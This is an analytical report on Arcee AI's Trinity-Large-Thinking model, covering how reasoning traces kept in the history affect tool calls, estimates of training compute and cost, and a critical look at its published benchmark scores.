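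Without the earlier reasoning in the conversation history, the second reply can go wrong in a way that Arcee AI's developer documentation page *Reasoning Traces* labels "xml_in_reasoning". The model writes the tool call before closing its reasoning, so the call's text ends up in the reasoning field and the list of tool calls is empty. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the server looks for tool calls only in the content, so the cancellation never runs.

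The card's sample loop stops at any reply without a tool call, so the client would exit the loop without reporting an error, and the subscription would stay active. If the model also closed its reasoning and wrote a confirmation, the customer would wrongly be told that the plan was cancelled.

This request would probably still work without the reasoning traces, because the messages contain the customer's wish and her number. Arcee AI writes that simple tasks may work without the traces, but that malformed calls can appear in complex tasks with many steps. It doesn't give failure rates or compare the same tasks with and without reasoning. The launch version of the card said that the traces had to stay in context, but it did not mention malformed calls or include the subscription example. Arcee added both later, probably because users had run into the problem.

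### What the model may be missing

Arcee AI attributes the misplaced calls to an earlier reply that "likely lost reasoning context", had an invalid format, or both. It doesn't explain why this would lead to that particular error, but a possible explanation can be inferred from the template.

Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompt. When the client drops the reasoning from the history, the model's previous reply begins directly with a tool call. The template has already opened a reasoning tag for the new reply, so if the model follows that pattern, its tool call ends up inside the reasoning. Each reply without reasoning strengthens the pattern, which would explain why the problem is worse on long tasks.

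Arcee probably trained Thinking on few histories with missing reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the simplest approach is to keep everything the model wrote. Removing old reasoning traces changes the earlier text, so the trainer may no longer have the tokens the model was given when it generated its reply. The *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's post-training library, describes a modified Qwen3 template that keeps every trace so that adding a tool result doesn't alter earlier text. Arcee hasn't said that it trained Thinking this way, but the model's template is consistent with it. Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains open models, advises developers in general to serve a model the way they trained it.

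The model also loses the information in the traces. Some of it survives elsewhere. In the flight example, the date and price limit are also in the tool call. But a decision against something usually leaves no other record. In the invented coding session, an agent might work out in its trace that rounding all three shares up would turn $10.00 into $10.02, and reject the idea. Without the trace, it might try that fix a few steps later. Such losses would make an agent repeat itself or lose track of its task, and vLLM lists missing reasoning as something to check when the model becomes incoherent after a few tool calls.

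Arcee has published no experiment that separates the two effects, but a simple one is possible. When the reasoning field is present but empty, Arcee's template writes an empty pair of tags, which restores the pattern without the content. If the malformed calls stopped with these empty tags in place, the missing pattern would be the main cause.

Missing reasoning may not be the only cause. The *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, a community template for one of Alibaba's models, has an option that turns reasoning off whenever tools are available. The option is meant to keep tool calls from leaking into the trace, and it doesn't involve earlier reasoning.

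### The cost of a longer history

At the earlier estimate of 1,500 tokens of reasoning per step and 1,500 for the tool call and its result, keeping the reasoning increases the history after 40 steps from 60,000 tokens to 120,000 and adds about 3.7 GB to the attention cache. Because each request repeats the history, the 40 prompts total 2.34 million tokens with the reasoning and 1.17 million without it. At $0.25 per million input tokens, that costs about 59 cents instead of 29. The session also reaches the 262,144-token limit after 87 steps instead of 174.

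Keeping every trace makes processing faster because a new message doesn't change the earlier text, so the server can reuse most of the cache from the previous request. If a template removes old traces when the user sends a new message, the server has to reprocess everything after the first removed trace.

When a history becomes too long, Arcee AI advises removing whole old turns before stripping the reasoning from recent ones. The remaining turns then keep the reasoning that the model relies on. But an old turn may contain a fact that appears nowhere else. In the subscription session, for example, the model would lose the customer number if the client removed the lookup.

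A summary can preserve some of those facts. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program from Nous Research, can replace older messages with a summary. *How to Use Hermes Agent with Trinity Large Thinking* (Ravishankar and Bresnu, 2026) sets it to do so at half the context limit and to allow up to 60 tool calls per task. At 3,000 tokens per step, the conversation would reach half of the 262,144-token limit after about 43 steps. An agent that used all 60 calls would therefore finish the task with only a summary of its early steps.

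### How other models treat earlier reasoning

Other developers' models differ mainly in what happens to their reasoning traces when the user sends a new message. Some keep the traces while they work on one request and drop them when the next one arrives, which Fireworks AI's *thinking history* calls "interleaved". It calls models that also keep traces across requests "preserved". The table combines Fireworks AI's descriptions with the account of Qwen3 in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*.

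| Model | Earlier reasoning |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5 | Stays until the user's next message |
| GLM 5.1 and 5.2 | Stays until the next message by default; developers can keep all of it |
| Qwen 3.6, Kimi K2.6 | Developers can choose either |
| GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8 27B | All of it stays by default; developers can change this |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | All of it stays |
| DeepSeek V4 | All of it stays if tools are available; otherwise until the next message |
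| Trinity-Large-Thinking | All of it stays, if the client returns it |

Trinity's requirement to keep earlier reasoning is normal within a single agent task. Fireworks AI's *Reasoning* shows raw prompts for two models from late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax-M2, that also contain the earlier reasoning after a tool call. Trinity goes further by keeping reasoning from before the user's latest message, and newer versions of GLM, Qwen and Kimi have moved in the same direction.

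Models also differ in how well they can handle a missing reasoning trace. GLM-5.1's *chat template.jinja* leaves a closing tag where it removes a trace, so the shortened reply still has a consistent form, while Trinity's template leaves nothing in the trace's place.

Some services reject incomplete histories. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* explains that its service for the MiMo models returns an error if a past reply with tool calls lacks its reasoning. Xiaomi says an incomplete history may weaken instruction following and increase hallucinations. DeepSeek's service returns a similar error, which a developer posted on the LangChain forum under the title *Missing `reasoning_content` field*. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes another option for Claude, in which software between the client and the model can turn reasoning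 off for a turn if the earlier traces are missing.

Arcee "strongly" recommends the reasoning field but doesn't require it. A request without it succeeds, and the first sign of trouble may be a bad tool call many steps later. Rejecting such requests would inconvenience developers at first but make the mistake much easier to find.

### Problems in agent software

A client that returns the reasoning can still lose it by using the wrong field name. vLLM renamed the field from reasoning_content to reasoning, and Arcee AI warns that some versions ignore the old name in incoming messages. The card's sample code still uses the old name, so a developer who follows it on one of those versions could send the model no reasoning. Arcee's template accepts both names, but those versions discard the old field before the template runs. Arcee AI recommends copying the text to the new field. Its own hosted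 service accepts either name.

Arcee's first instructions were also confusing. In the launch version of the model card, Arcee asked developers to return both the reasoning and the content, with the reasoning inside its tags in the message. On the model's Hugging Face page, the user rdsm asked how to include both. With Arcee's template, a developer who sent the tagged trace in the content as well as the separate reasoning field would give the model the same trace twice. Under the current card's simpler rule, developers return the field and the template adds the tags.

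Arcee also tells developers to send an empty string instead of null when a reply contains only a tool call, because null can contribute to malformed output in some integrations. The template treats the two alike, so the problem probably arises in other software. The card's sample code passes the content back unchanged, so it doesn't follow this advice.

The template had another bug, unrelated to reasoning. A tool argument named "items" could conflict with a built-in function of the same name and prevent the template from producing a prompt. A user called Bennybo submitted a fix, which Arcee AI merged.

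OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, uses another field, called reasoning_details. Clients should return this field unchanged, and OpenRouter then converts it to the form Trinity needs. Developers can check the conversion with a debugging option that shows the request OpenRouter sent.

Hermes Agent can have trouble when it switches providers mid-task. In *fix(agent): rebuild api_messages after provider fallback to apply reasoning requirements*, the developer bradhallett describes Hermes sending DeepSeek a history prepared for GLM-5.1, without the reasoning fields DeepSeek required. DeepSeek rejected it, and bradhallett proposed rebuilding the history after each switch. The report doesn't involve Trinity, but the same mistake would be harder to notice with Trinity because Arcee's service wouldn't return an error. Hermes has some protection against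 the empty replies that can follow. In the project's *Commit Graph*, the developer Teknium describes a step that lets a model continue after a reply containing only reasoning, whereas the card's sample loop would stop.

The clearest conflict concerns OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. In the model card, Arcee AI calls Thinking a "drop-in brain" for OpenClaw and writes that the program preserves the model's full replies between steps. OpenClaw's set-up guide, *Arcee AI*, lists Thinking as the default Arcee model but with tools disabled, although Preview and Mini can use tools. If the guide is correct, a user who accepted the default would get an agent that could reason and reply but couldn't act.

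OpenClaw gives no reason for the restriction. Malformed calls may have prompted it, or the entry in the list of models may be overcautious or mistaken. OpenClaw has fixed a related fault for another model, MiMo. A test version began sending MiMo's reasoning back to Xiaomi's service, which fixed the turns that followed a tool call (OpenClaw, 2026).

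## Computing power and cost

Arcee and its partners have given three different counts of the chips used to train Trinity Large: 2,048 B300s, about a thousand B300s, and 1,152 H100s. These counts are consistent if each refers to a different stage of training.

### Which chips did which work

| Chips | Source | Stage it probably describes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 B300s | All accounts | Pretraining | Very high |
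| The same cluster | Sirovatka and colleagues | Preview's SFT and RL | High for the place, lower for the number of chips RL used |
| About 1,000 B300s | Interconnects | RL in January | Fairly high |
| 1,152 H100s | Atkins | Thinking's SFT and RL after January | Fairly high |

In the technical report, Sirovatka and colleagues list the whole cluster as the hardware for Preview's RL. Atkins told Interconnects that having so many chips made RL harder, so the team "split the nodes in half" and used about a thousand of them. Most likely, Sirovatka and colleagues were describing the whole cluster and Atkins was describing the part that RL used. He could also have meant that half the chips generated rollouts while the other half trained the model, since the RL software separates those jobs. In that case, RL used the whole cluster.

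Only the launch post mentions the H100s. In one sentence summing up nine months of work, Atkins says that pretraining ran on B300s and post-training on H100s. Preview's post-training ran on B300s, so the H100s must have been used for Thinking. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the January announcement of Preview, mentioned that the company was still using computing power on the reasoning version, and Atkins already had test scores from it. The first rounds of Thinking's training therefore probably ran on B300s, before it moved to H100s. By the chips' rated speeds, the 1,152 H100s had about a quarter of the pretraining cluster's capacity.

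Thinking's model card lists only the 2,048 B300s, apparently because Arcee AI copied the infrastructure details from Preview's card. The three lines are identical on both cards, and they describe the method used in pretraining to divide the work among chips. NVIDIA's case study, which promotes the newer chips, doesn't give a chip count for post-training either. It mentions the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, only for serving the finished model.

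### Pretraining at a tenth of the rated speed

A standard rule of thumb gives the computation needed for training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to change the parameters takes about four more. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10²⁴, operations. This is roughly an eighth of the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The estimate leaves out the computing used to write the synthetic text. If DatologyAI used a model with 8 billion parameters, for example, writing 8 trillion tokens would add about a tenth to the total.

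Arcee AI says pretraining took 33 days, not counting context extension or post-training. On 2,048 B300 chips, that is 1.62 million GPU-hours. Each chip averaged about 227 trillion operations per second, only about 10% of its rated speed of about 2,250 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs for large dense models commonly reach 35 to 45%.

Part of the gap may come from the estimate. The rule of thumb ignores the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add at most a fifth to the computation at the sequence length Arcee used. The 33 days may also include the ten unstable days at the start, in which case the successful run took 23 days. At the run's average pace of about two days per trillion tokens, ten days would have been enough for about five attempts that each failed after a trillion tokens. With both corrections, the chips would have run at about 17% of their rated speed,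 which is still low.

The model's design explains some of the rest. *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), a set of slides by an engineer at Prime Intellect, lists the vector length of 3,072 and the choice of 4 experts out of 256 among the problems. Short vectors make matrix multiplications smaller, which leaves more of a large chip idle. The experts also create traffic between chips. Each chip in an eight-chip machine handled 32 of a layer's 256 routed experts, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every expert layer.

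The cluster was also new and unreliable. Sirovatka recalls that upgrading PyTorch, the software the training code is built on, slowed training by 10%. Sirovatka and colleagues write that early test versions didn't fully support the B300 and later ones ran slower on it, so the team searched for one that worked well. A later upgrade made training about 5% faster. Chips failed intermittently until firmware updates reduced the faults, and Atkins told Interconnects that the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. An alarm went off if three minutes passed without a completed training update, which took about 20 seconds on average. Returning from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic also slowed training somewhat, since the chips can do up to twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

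Arcee still saved a lot of computation by using a sparse model. A dense model with 398 billion parameters would have needed about 30 times as many operations to train on the same text. Even with the cluster running at 40% of its rated speed, training would have taken more than eight months, though the dense model would probably have been stronger. Atkins told VentureBeat that training Trinity Large on Hopper chips would have taken two to three months, by which time competitors would have moved on to a new generation of models.

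### Estimates for post-training

The same rule works for supervised fine-tuning. One pass over 230 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² operations, or 1.4% of the pretraining total. The full B300 cluster, running at its average pretraining speed, would finish this in about 11 hours. Three passes, the number Arcee planned for its largest earlier dataset, would take about 4% of the pretraining total. Preview's 20 billion tokens would have taken about an hour.

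These figures are a little low because attention takes more compute on long examples. It could add about 60% for examples that fill a 64K-token sequence. Loss masking hardly changes the figures, since the model still has to process masked text such as test logs. Even with generous assumptions, fine-tuning took much less compute than pretraining. Context extension did too, at 0.7% of pretraining by the simple rule and about 2% if every document had filled a 256K sequence.

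For reinforcement learning, the rule needs two more numbers:

operations ≈ 8 × active parameters × rollouts × tokens per rollout

The factor is 8 because the model first generates each token, at about two operations per parameter, and then trains on it, at about six. A million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each would take 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining, and ten million of 60,000 tokens would take nearly 5%. Both figures are guesses, because Arcee has published neither the number of rollouts nor their length, and no public information makes one more likely than the other.

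The computing used for RL can't be estimated reliably from time either, because Arcee hasn't said how long the RL ran. The two months of work before Thinking's release also included SFT, and probably time spent building environments, fixing code and testing checkpoints, when some chips may have been idle or used for something else. Even an exact number of GPU-hours would give only a rough count of operations, because generating rollouts tends to use less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does.

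The two stages of post-training on the H100s used at most about 1.7 million H100-hours in total, the amount all 1,152 chips would have used running without a break for two full months. That is slightly more than the GPU-hours of pretraining, but an H100's rated speed is less than half that of a B300, so the total capacity would be about 45% of what pretraining had available. This maximum doesn't include any earlier work on the B300s.

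The true figure could be far below the ceiling. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes an RL run on long agent tasks that used 144 H200s for 18 days, or about 62,000 GPU-hours. That is less than a twenty-fifth of Arcee's ceiling, although DaisyRose uses 27 billion parameters for every token, twice as many as Trinity Large. The run had only 1,200 tasks, with sessions of up to a million tokens, and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of command-line work, from 5.6% to 12.0%. RadixArk develops the software it used for training and wants to show that it is efficient, but it published the number of chips, days and tasks, so outsiders can calculate how much computing the run took.

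### What the $20 million paid for

In January 2026, Arcee AI said that "this entire effort" had cost $20 million, which covered computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. The money paid for four models in six months, presumably the 2025 lineup of AFM-4.5B, Nano, Mini and Large.

Press reports have often applied the $20 million figure to less than it covers. VentureBeat called the 33-day training of Trinity Large a "$20 million training run". The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* also linked the sum to those 33 days, and its headline presents the sum as the price of building the reasoning model. But Arcee gave the figure two months before it released that model. The figure may include the first weeks of the reasoning model's training, but it can't include the work done in February and March. Arcee hasn't published the cost of that work. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour,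 the upper limit of 1.7 million hours would cost about $3.4 million, not counting salaries and data.

The $20 million can't be the normal price of the pretraining run, because over 1.62 million GPU-hours it would come to more than $12 an hour for each B300, well above typical rental prices. At an assumed $4 an hour, the run would have cost about $6.5 million. Atkins told Interconnects that the smaller models trained on 512 H200s, Nano for a little over 30 days and Mini for about 45. That adds up to roughly 0.9 million GPU-hours, or somewhat less, because both runs started on smaller clusters.

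The accounts of how much Arcee risked are easier to reconcile. Garfinkle (2026), in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*, reports that McQuade had $30 million in the bank when he decided to build models from scratch. The 65 to 70% that he committed therefore comes to $19.5 to $21 million. VentureBeat puts Arcee's total capital at just under $50 million, and $20 million is about 40% of that. The Decoder rounds this up to half of the venture capital raised to date.

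McQuade also told Garfinkle that Arcee could comfortably call itself the most efficient lab in the world. Garfinkle compares Arcee's $20 million with the reported cost of under $6 million for a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek's figure was an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. The comparable figure for Trinity Large is the $6.5 million, which is based on a guessed rental price.

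### Price per token and cost per finished task

At launch, Arcee charged $0.90 per million output tokens for Thinking, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Atkins's "roughly 96% cheaper" comes from these prices, since $0.90 is 3.6% of $25. NVIDIA puts the difference from leading closed models, which it doesn't name, at a more cautious "around 20x". Atkins's figure compares only the price of a token. But the price appears in the same sentence as Thinking's second place behind Opus on PinchBench, a test of agent tasks, so readers could easily conclude that Thinking does the same work for 4% of the money.

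An agent's bill depends mostly on input, because every request resends the session's history. The 40-step session from the previous section is an example, assuming the model writes 2,000 tokens per step. Input cost $0.25 per million tokens for Trinity-Large-Thinking and $5 for Opus.

| | Tokens | Thinking | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,340,000 | $0.59 | $11.70 |
| Output | 80,000 | $0.07 | $2.00 |
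| Total | 2,420,000 | $0.66 | $13.70 |

Arcee advertised the output price, but output accounts for only about a tenth of Thinking's bill. If the sessions were identical, Thinking would cost 95% less. Anthropic's discounts for repeated input could change that figure a lot.

Two models rarely produce identical sessions, though. One may write longer reasoning traces, take more steps or fail more often. If a user repeats failed attempts until one works, then on average:

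cost per finished task = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose Opus finishes the job in 40 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while Thinking needs 80 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. Doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input, so an attempt with Thinking now costs about $2.51. A finished task costs $4.19 with Thinking and $17.13 with Opus. Thinking is still 76% cheaper in this invented case, and the price gap is wide enough that it would often be cheaper in others. But the saving depends on the number of tokens and failures, and Atkins gives neither in the launch post. The formula also assumes that someone notices each failure and that failures do no harm, whereas an agent that cancels the wrong customer's subscription costs the business much more than the price of its tokens.

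Reflection, an American competitor, trained its 501-billion-parameter model to finish tasks in fewer tokens, and argues that this lowers the cost of each finished task (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). In January, Arcee AI said it was holding back Thinking, the reasoning version, partly because of "the extra tokens per output", which meant the model needed more training before it would be as useful as possible.

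Arcee's $0.90 price may also be more or less than it cost to run the model. A young company can sell below cost to win users, and Arcee was already giving Preview away on OpenRouter. Because the weights are open, customers can run Thinking themselves or buy it from another host instead of paying Arcee's price.

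## Arcee's own benchmark results

Arcee AI published nine benchmark scores for Thinking in April 2026, next to those of four competitors. Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model from Anthropic, and GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.5 are open models from Chinese companies. All four developers have since released newer versions. Arcee AI's model card gives these results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Thinking | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.5 |
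|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | Office and coding jobs in OpenClaw | 91.9 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| τ²-bench Airline | Customer service for an airline | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | Technical support for phone customers | 94.7 | 92.1 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls | 70.1 | 77.0 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 63.2 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
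| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 52.3 | 53.1 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96.3 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 76.3 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many academic subjects | 83.4 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 87.1 |

Trinity-Large-Thinking ranks first on τ²-bench Airline, second on PinchBench and joint second on AIME. It ranks last on SWE-bench Verified, IFBench and GPQA Diamond. The Decoder described these as strong agent results and weaker general reasoning. That description fits the customer service and office tasks, but fixing bugs is also agent work, and the model trails all four competitors at it.

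The table can't support Atkins's claim that Thinking is, on many axes, the strongest open model from outside China, because it includes no other open model from outside China.

Some of the gaps are also very small. This table converts the percentages for Thinking and Opus into tasks:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Thinking | Opus 4.6 | Thinking's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 23 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 0.3 behind |
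| τ²-bench Airline | 50 | 44 | 41 | 3 ahead |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 114 | 108 | 105 | 3 ahead |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 316 | 378 | 62 behind |

### PinchBench

Kilo Code, which sells a hosted version of OpenClaw, created PinchBench to help its users choose a model. Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* describes the 23 tasks in the version current when Thinking came out. In one, the agent turns a request into a calendar file with the right date, time and attendees. In others, it sorts emails by urgency, writes a 500-word blog post, or stores information and recalls it in a later session.

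A program grades some tasks by checking the agent's files and session record. Claude Opus grades others against a written rubric, and some tasks combine the two methods. Agents can earn partial credit, and the final score is the average over all tasks, so each task is worth about 4.3 points. The 1.4-point gap between Thinking and Opus 4.6 is about a third of one task, and slightly higher marks for a blog post and an email would close it. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Opus 4.6, the leader, and may favor writing that resembles its own.

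Scores vary much more than this between runs. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw* lists a best score of 94.7 and an average of 81.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of about three tasks. *OpenClaw-Skill* (2026), a study of how to train such agents, found a similar gap in a small Qwen model, which scored 67.5 at best and 53.8 on average. Kilo advises users to go by the average, because an agent that runs all day can't rely on a lucky attempt.

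Arcee AI doesn't say whether it used average or best scores, but its figure for GLM-5 hints that it used best scores. That figure is 86.4, which matches GLM-5's best score in Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on PinchBench*, a copy of results from late March 2026. GLM-5's average there is 80.3. Arcee's figures for Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 are higher than Wizwand's best scores of 87.4 and 87.1, but those scores could have risen since then if someone submitted better runs. If Thinking's 91.9 is also a best score, its usual result is probably lower, and its second place depends partly on how many runs each model had.

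The benchmark had faults, which its makers listed when they replaced it with a 148-task version in May. According to Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here*, grading sometimes began before the session record was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. At least one task was nearly impossible, and nine in ten models failed it about 95% of the time. A model that got no credit for that task could score at most 95.7, so the best models had very little room to differ.

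Settings matter too, and other developers have published theirs. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a small open model, names the judge and the search tool and gives a three-hour limit per task for the newer version of PinchBench. The model's developers also kept all of its reasoning in the history, which required adding the model to OpenClaw's list of models whose reasoning the program sends back.

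Arcee AI gives none of these settings for Thinking. The most important omission is how it handled the model's earlier reasoning, because Thinking can produce malformed tool calls when that reasoning is missing. If Arcee tested the model with the reasoning in place, a user whose copy of OpenClaw drops it may get worse results than they would expect from the score of 91.9.

### τ²-bench

In τ²-bench, a second language model plays a customer who needs help. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: Airline, Retail and Telecom. In Airline, the agent has a written company policy and twelve tools for reading and changing a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A customer might ask to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The agent must refuse but can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

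*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the two checks an Airline attempt has to pass. The agent must have given the customer all the required information, and the database must be in the correct state at the end. There is no partial credit, so one wrong change can make a long and otherwise correct conversation fail. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in an action that changed data cut the odds of success by up to 92% on τ-bench, the older benchmark from which the Airline part comes.

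In Telecom, the customer also has tools, which control a simulated phone. The agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the problem is fixed, for instance whether the phone has service again. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 such tasks by combining simple faults, then chose 114 with a balanced range of difficulty.

Thinking's six-point lead over Opus on Airline comes from three tasks out of 50. If a model's true success rate were 85%, its score on 50 independent tasks would typically vary by about five points from run to run, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

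Arcee AI doesn't say how many runs the scores come from, whether it tested the competitors itself or took their scores from elsewhere, or which model played the customer. GLM-5's 80.5 on Airline would be 40.25 tasks out of 50, so it must be an average, and four runs would fit. MiniMax's and Kimi's Telecom scores don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks either, but would fit averages of three runs.

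Faulty tasks add to the uncertainty. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a Princeton University benchmarking project, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks in the original Airline set have known problems. The project's page on a cleaned set, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives examples. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would fail those tasks.

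Only 26 of the original tasks have no known problem, so a model that passed 44 of them must have passed at least 18 faulty ones. Either many of the faults don't prevent a good agent from passing, or Arcee used a corrected version. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, an encyclopedia-style article, reports that the maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench. Arcee's table uses the name "Tau2" without a version number. In either case, errors in a few answer keys could create or remove a lead of three tasks.

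Telecom's problem is that it has become too easy. In 2025, Barres and colleagues measured success rates of 34% for GPT-4.1 and 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, now scores 99.1%. The simulated customer also had an error rate of 16% in the original tests, including 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in Retail. Gaps of a few points near the top therefore reveal little about which model is the better agent.

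At the top of the model card, Arcee AI advertises "94.7% on τ²-Bench". That is the score for Telecom alone, where Thinking ranks third of five models, behind GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Thinking passed about 152 of the 164 tasks in Airline and Telecom combined (92.7%), practically the same number as GLM-5. Arcee's table doesn't include Retail, the largest of the three parts, with 115 tasks.

### Tool calls and precise instructions

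BFCL v4 is the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In a basic task, the model receives a request and a list of functions, and must write the correct call with the correct arguments. A program compares the call with the accepted answers. Some tasks need several calls over several turns. Others have no suitable function, and the model should make no call. Version 4 added tasks that require the model to search the web or to store and retrieve information. The set has several thousand test cases, and the overall score is a weighted average of the category scores.

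Thinking scored 70.1, within two points of the three open models and seven points behind Opus. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the model is unusually good at calling tools, which was one of Arcee's main aims. Thinking did better against the other models on PinchBench and Airline, where the agent also has to handle a whole job or conversation.

IFBench tests whether a model's output meets exact requirements. For example, a prompt might ask for a product description with exactly four sentences and no commas. According to Artificial Analysis, the benchmark uses 58 kinds of constraint, chosen to differ from those that models usually train on. A program can check each one, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

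On IFBench, Thinking's 52.3 is close to Opus's 53.1, but the three open models are 18 to 23 points ahead. Atkins lists "cleaner instruction following" among the benefits of Thinking, but he was comparing it with Preview, for which Arcee has published no IFBench score. Thinking may therefore be much better than Preview at following instructions and still be well behind the other open models.

Thinking's Airline score suggests that it follows a written policy well, so its low IFBench score doesn't mean that it ignores a company's rules. Opus does equally badly on IFBench and is a very capable agent. Constraints like IFBench's suit reinforcement learning because a program can check them, so developers can probably raise their scores quickly by training on many similar ones. The other open models may have had more of this training. The risk to users is greatest where other software depends on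 an exact format, since an extra section in a report could stop an automated process.

### Coding

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. It has to fix the problem without seeing the tests used to check its changes. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that everything else still works. The agent solves a problem only if all of them pass.

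Thinking scored 63.2%, solving 38 fewer problems than Kimi-K2.5 and 62 fewer than Opus. These gaps are too large for chance alone to explain, and they fit the modest hopes for coding that Atkins expressed at launch.

This is the only row for which Arcee AI names the test software. All five models ran in mini-swe-agent-v2, a simple agent program. Using the same program makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show what each model can do with software that suits it better. The software developer Simon Willison makes a similar point about the benchmark's own leaderboard, which gives every model the same system prompt. GLM-5, for example, scored 72.8% in Arcee's table, but its developer reported 77.8%, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Trinity-Large-Thinking might also do better in another program.

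The benchmark had lost much of its value before Thinking came out. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) why it would no longer report scores on the set, which it had created in 2024. Its reviewers had examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

Some tests require details that the problem description doesn't mention. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix fails if the programmer chose any other name. Other tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. Thinking scores far below that, so faulty tests can't explain most of its failures.

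Memorised answers are harder to correct for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The projects are public, and AI developers often train models on public code. Models trained on a fix are also more likely to produce the unstated details that faulty tests require. OpenAI didn't test Trinity or the three Chinese models, so part of Thinking's deficit could reflect less exposure to the answers. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

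Arcee AI also advertises a score of 98.2% on LiveCodeBench under agentic performance, but this benchmark uses problems from programming competitions, which are closer to AIME than to an agent's work. Arcee AI doesn't compare the score with another model's or give the dates of the problems used. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, so a score means little without those dates. The score is also missing from the card's table, where the only 98.2 is GLM-5's result on Telecom. It may be a copying error, although a model that does so well on AIME could plausibly score very high on LiveCodeBench.

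### Preview, the January checkpoint and Thinking

Thinking can be compared with earlier versions on three tests. Sirovatka and colleagues give scores for Preview, and in January Atkins gave Interconnects approximate scores that are almost certainly for the unfinished reasoning model.

| Benchmark | Preview | Reasoning model in January | Thinking | Share of the total gain present in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
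| AIME 2025 | 24.4 | About 85 | 96.3 | 84% |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.3 | 75 | 76.3 | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.3 | 82 | 83.4 | 83% |

Most of the improvement over Preview therefore came before the last two months of work. Scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro rose by less than two points in those months. The January figures are rounded and were recalled from memory, so gains this small may not be real.

The percentage in the last column understates the late progress on AIME 2025, because a model already near the maximum score can't gain many more points. On the test's 30 problems, the average number of wrong answers fell from about four or five to about one.

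AIME 2025 took place well before Arcee trained Trinity Large, so its problems may have been in the training data. Pretraining alone can't explain the jump in the score, since Preview had the same pretraining and got only 24.4. But Thinking's much larger post-training dataset could have included these problems or very similar ones. Arcee hasn't said whether it checked for this.

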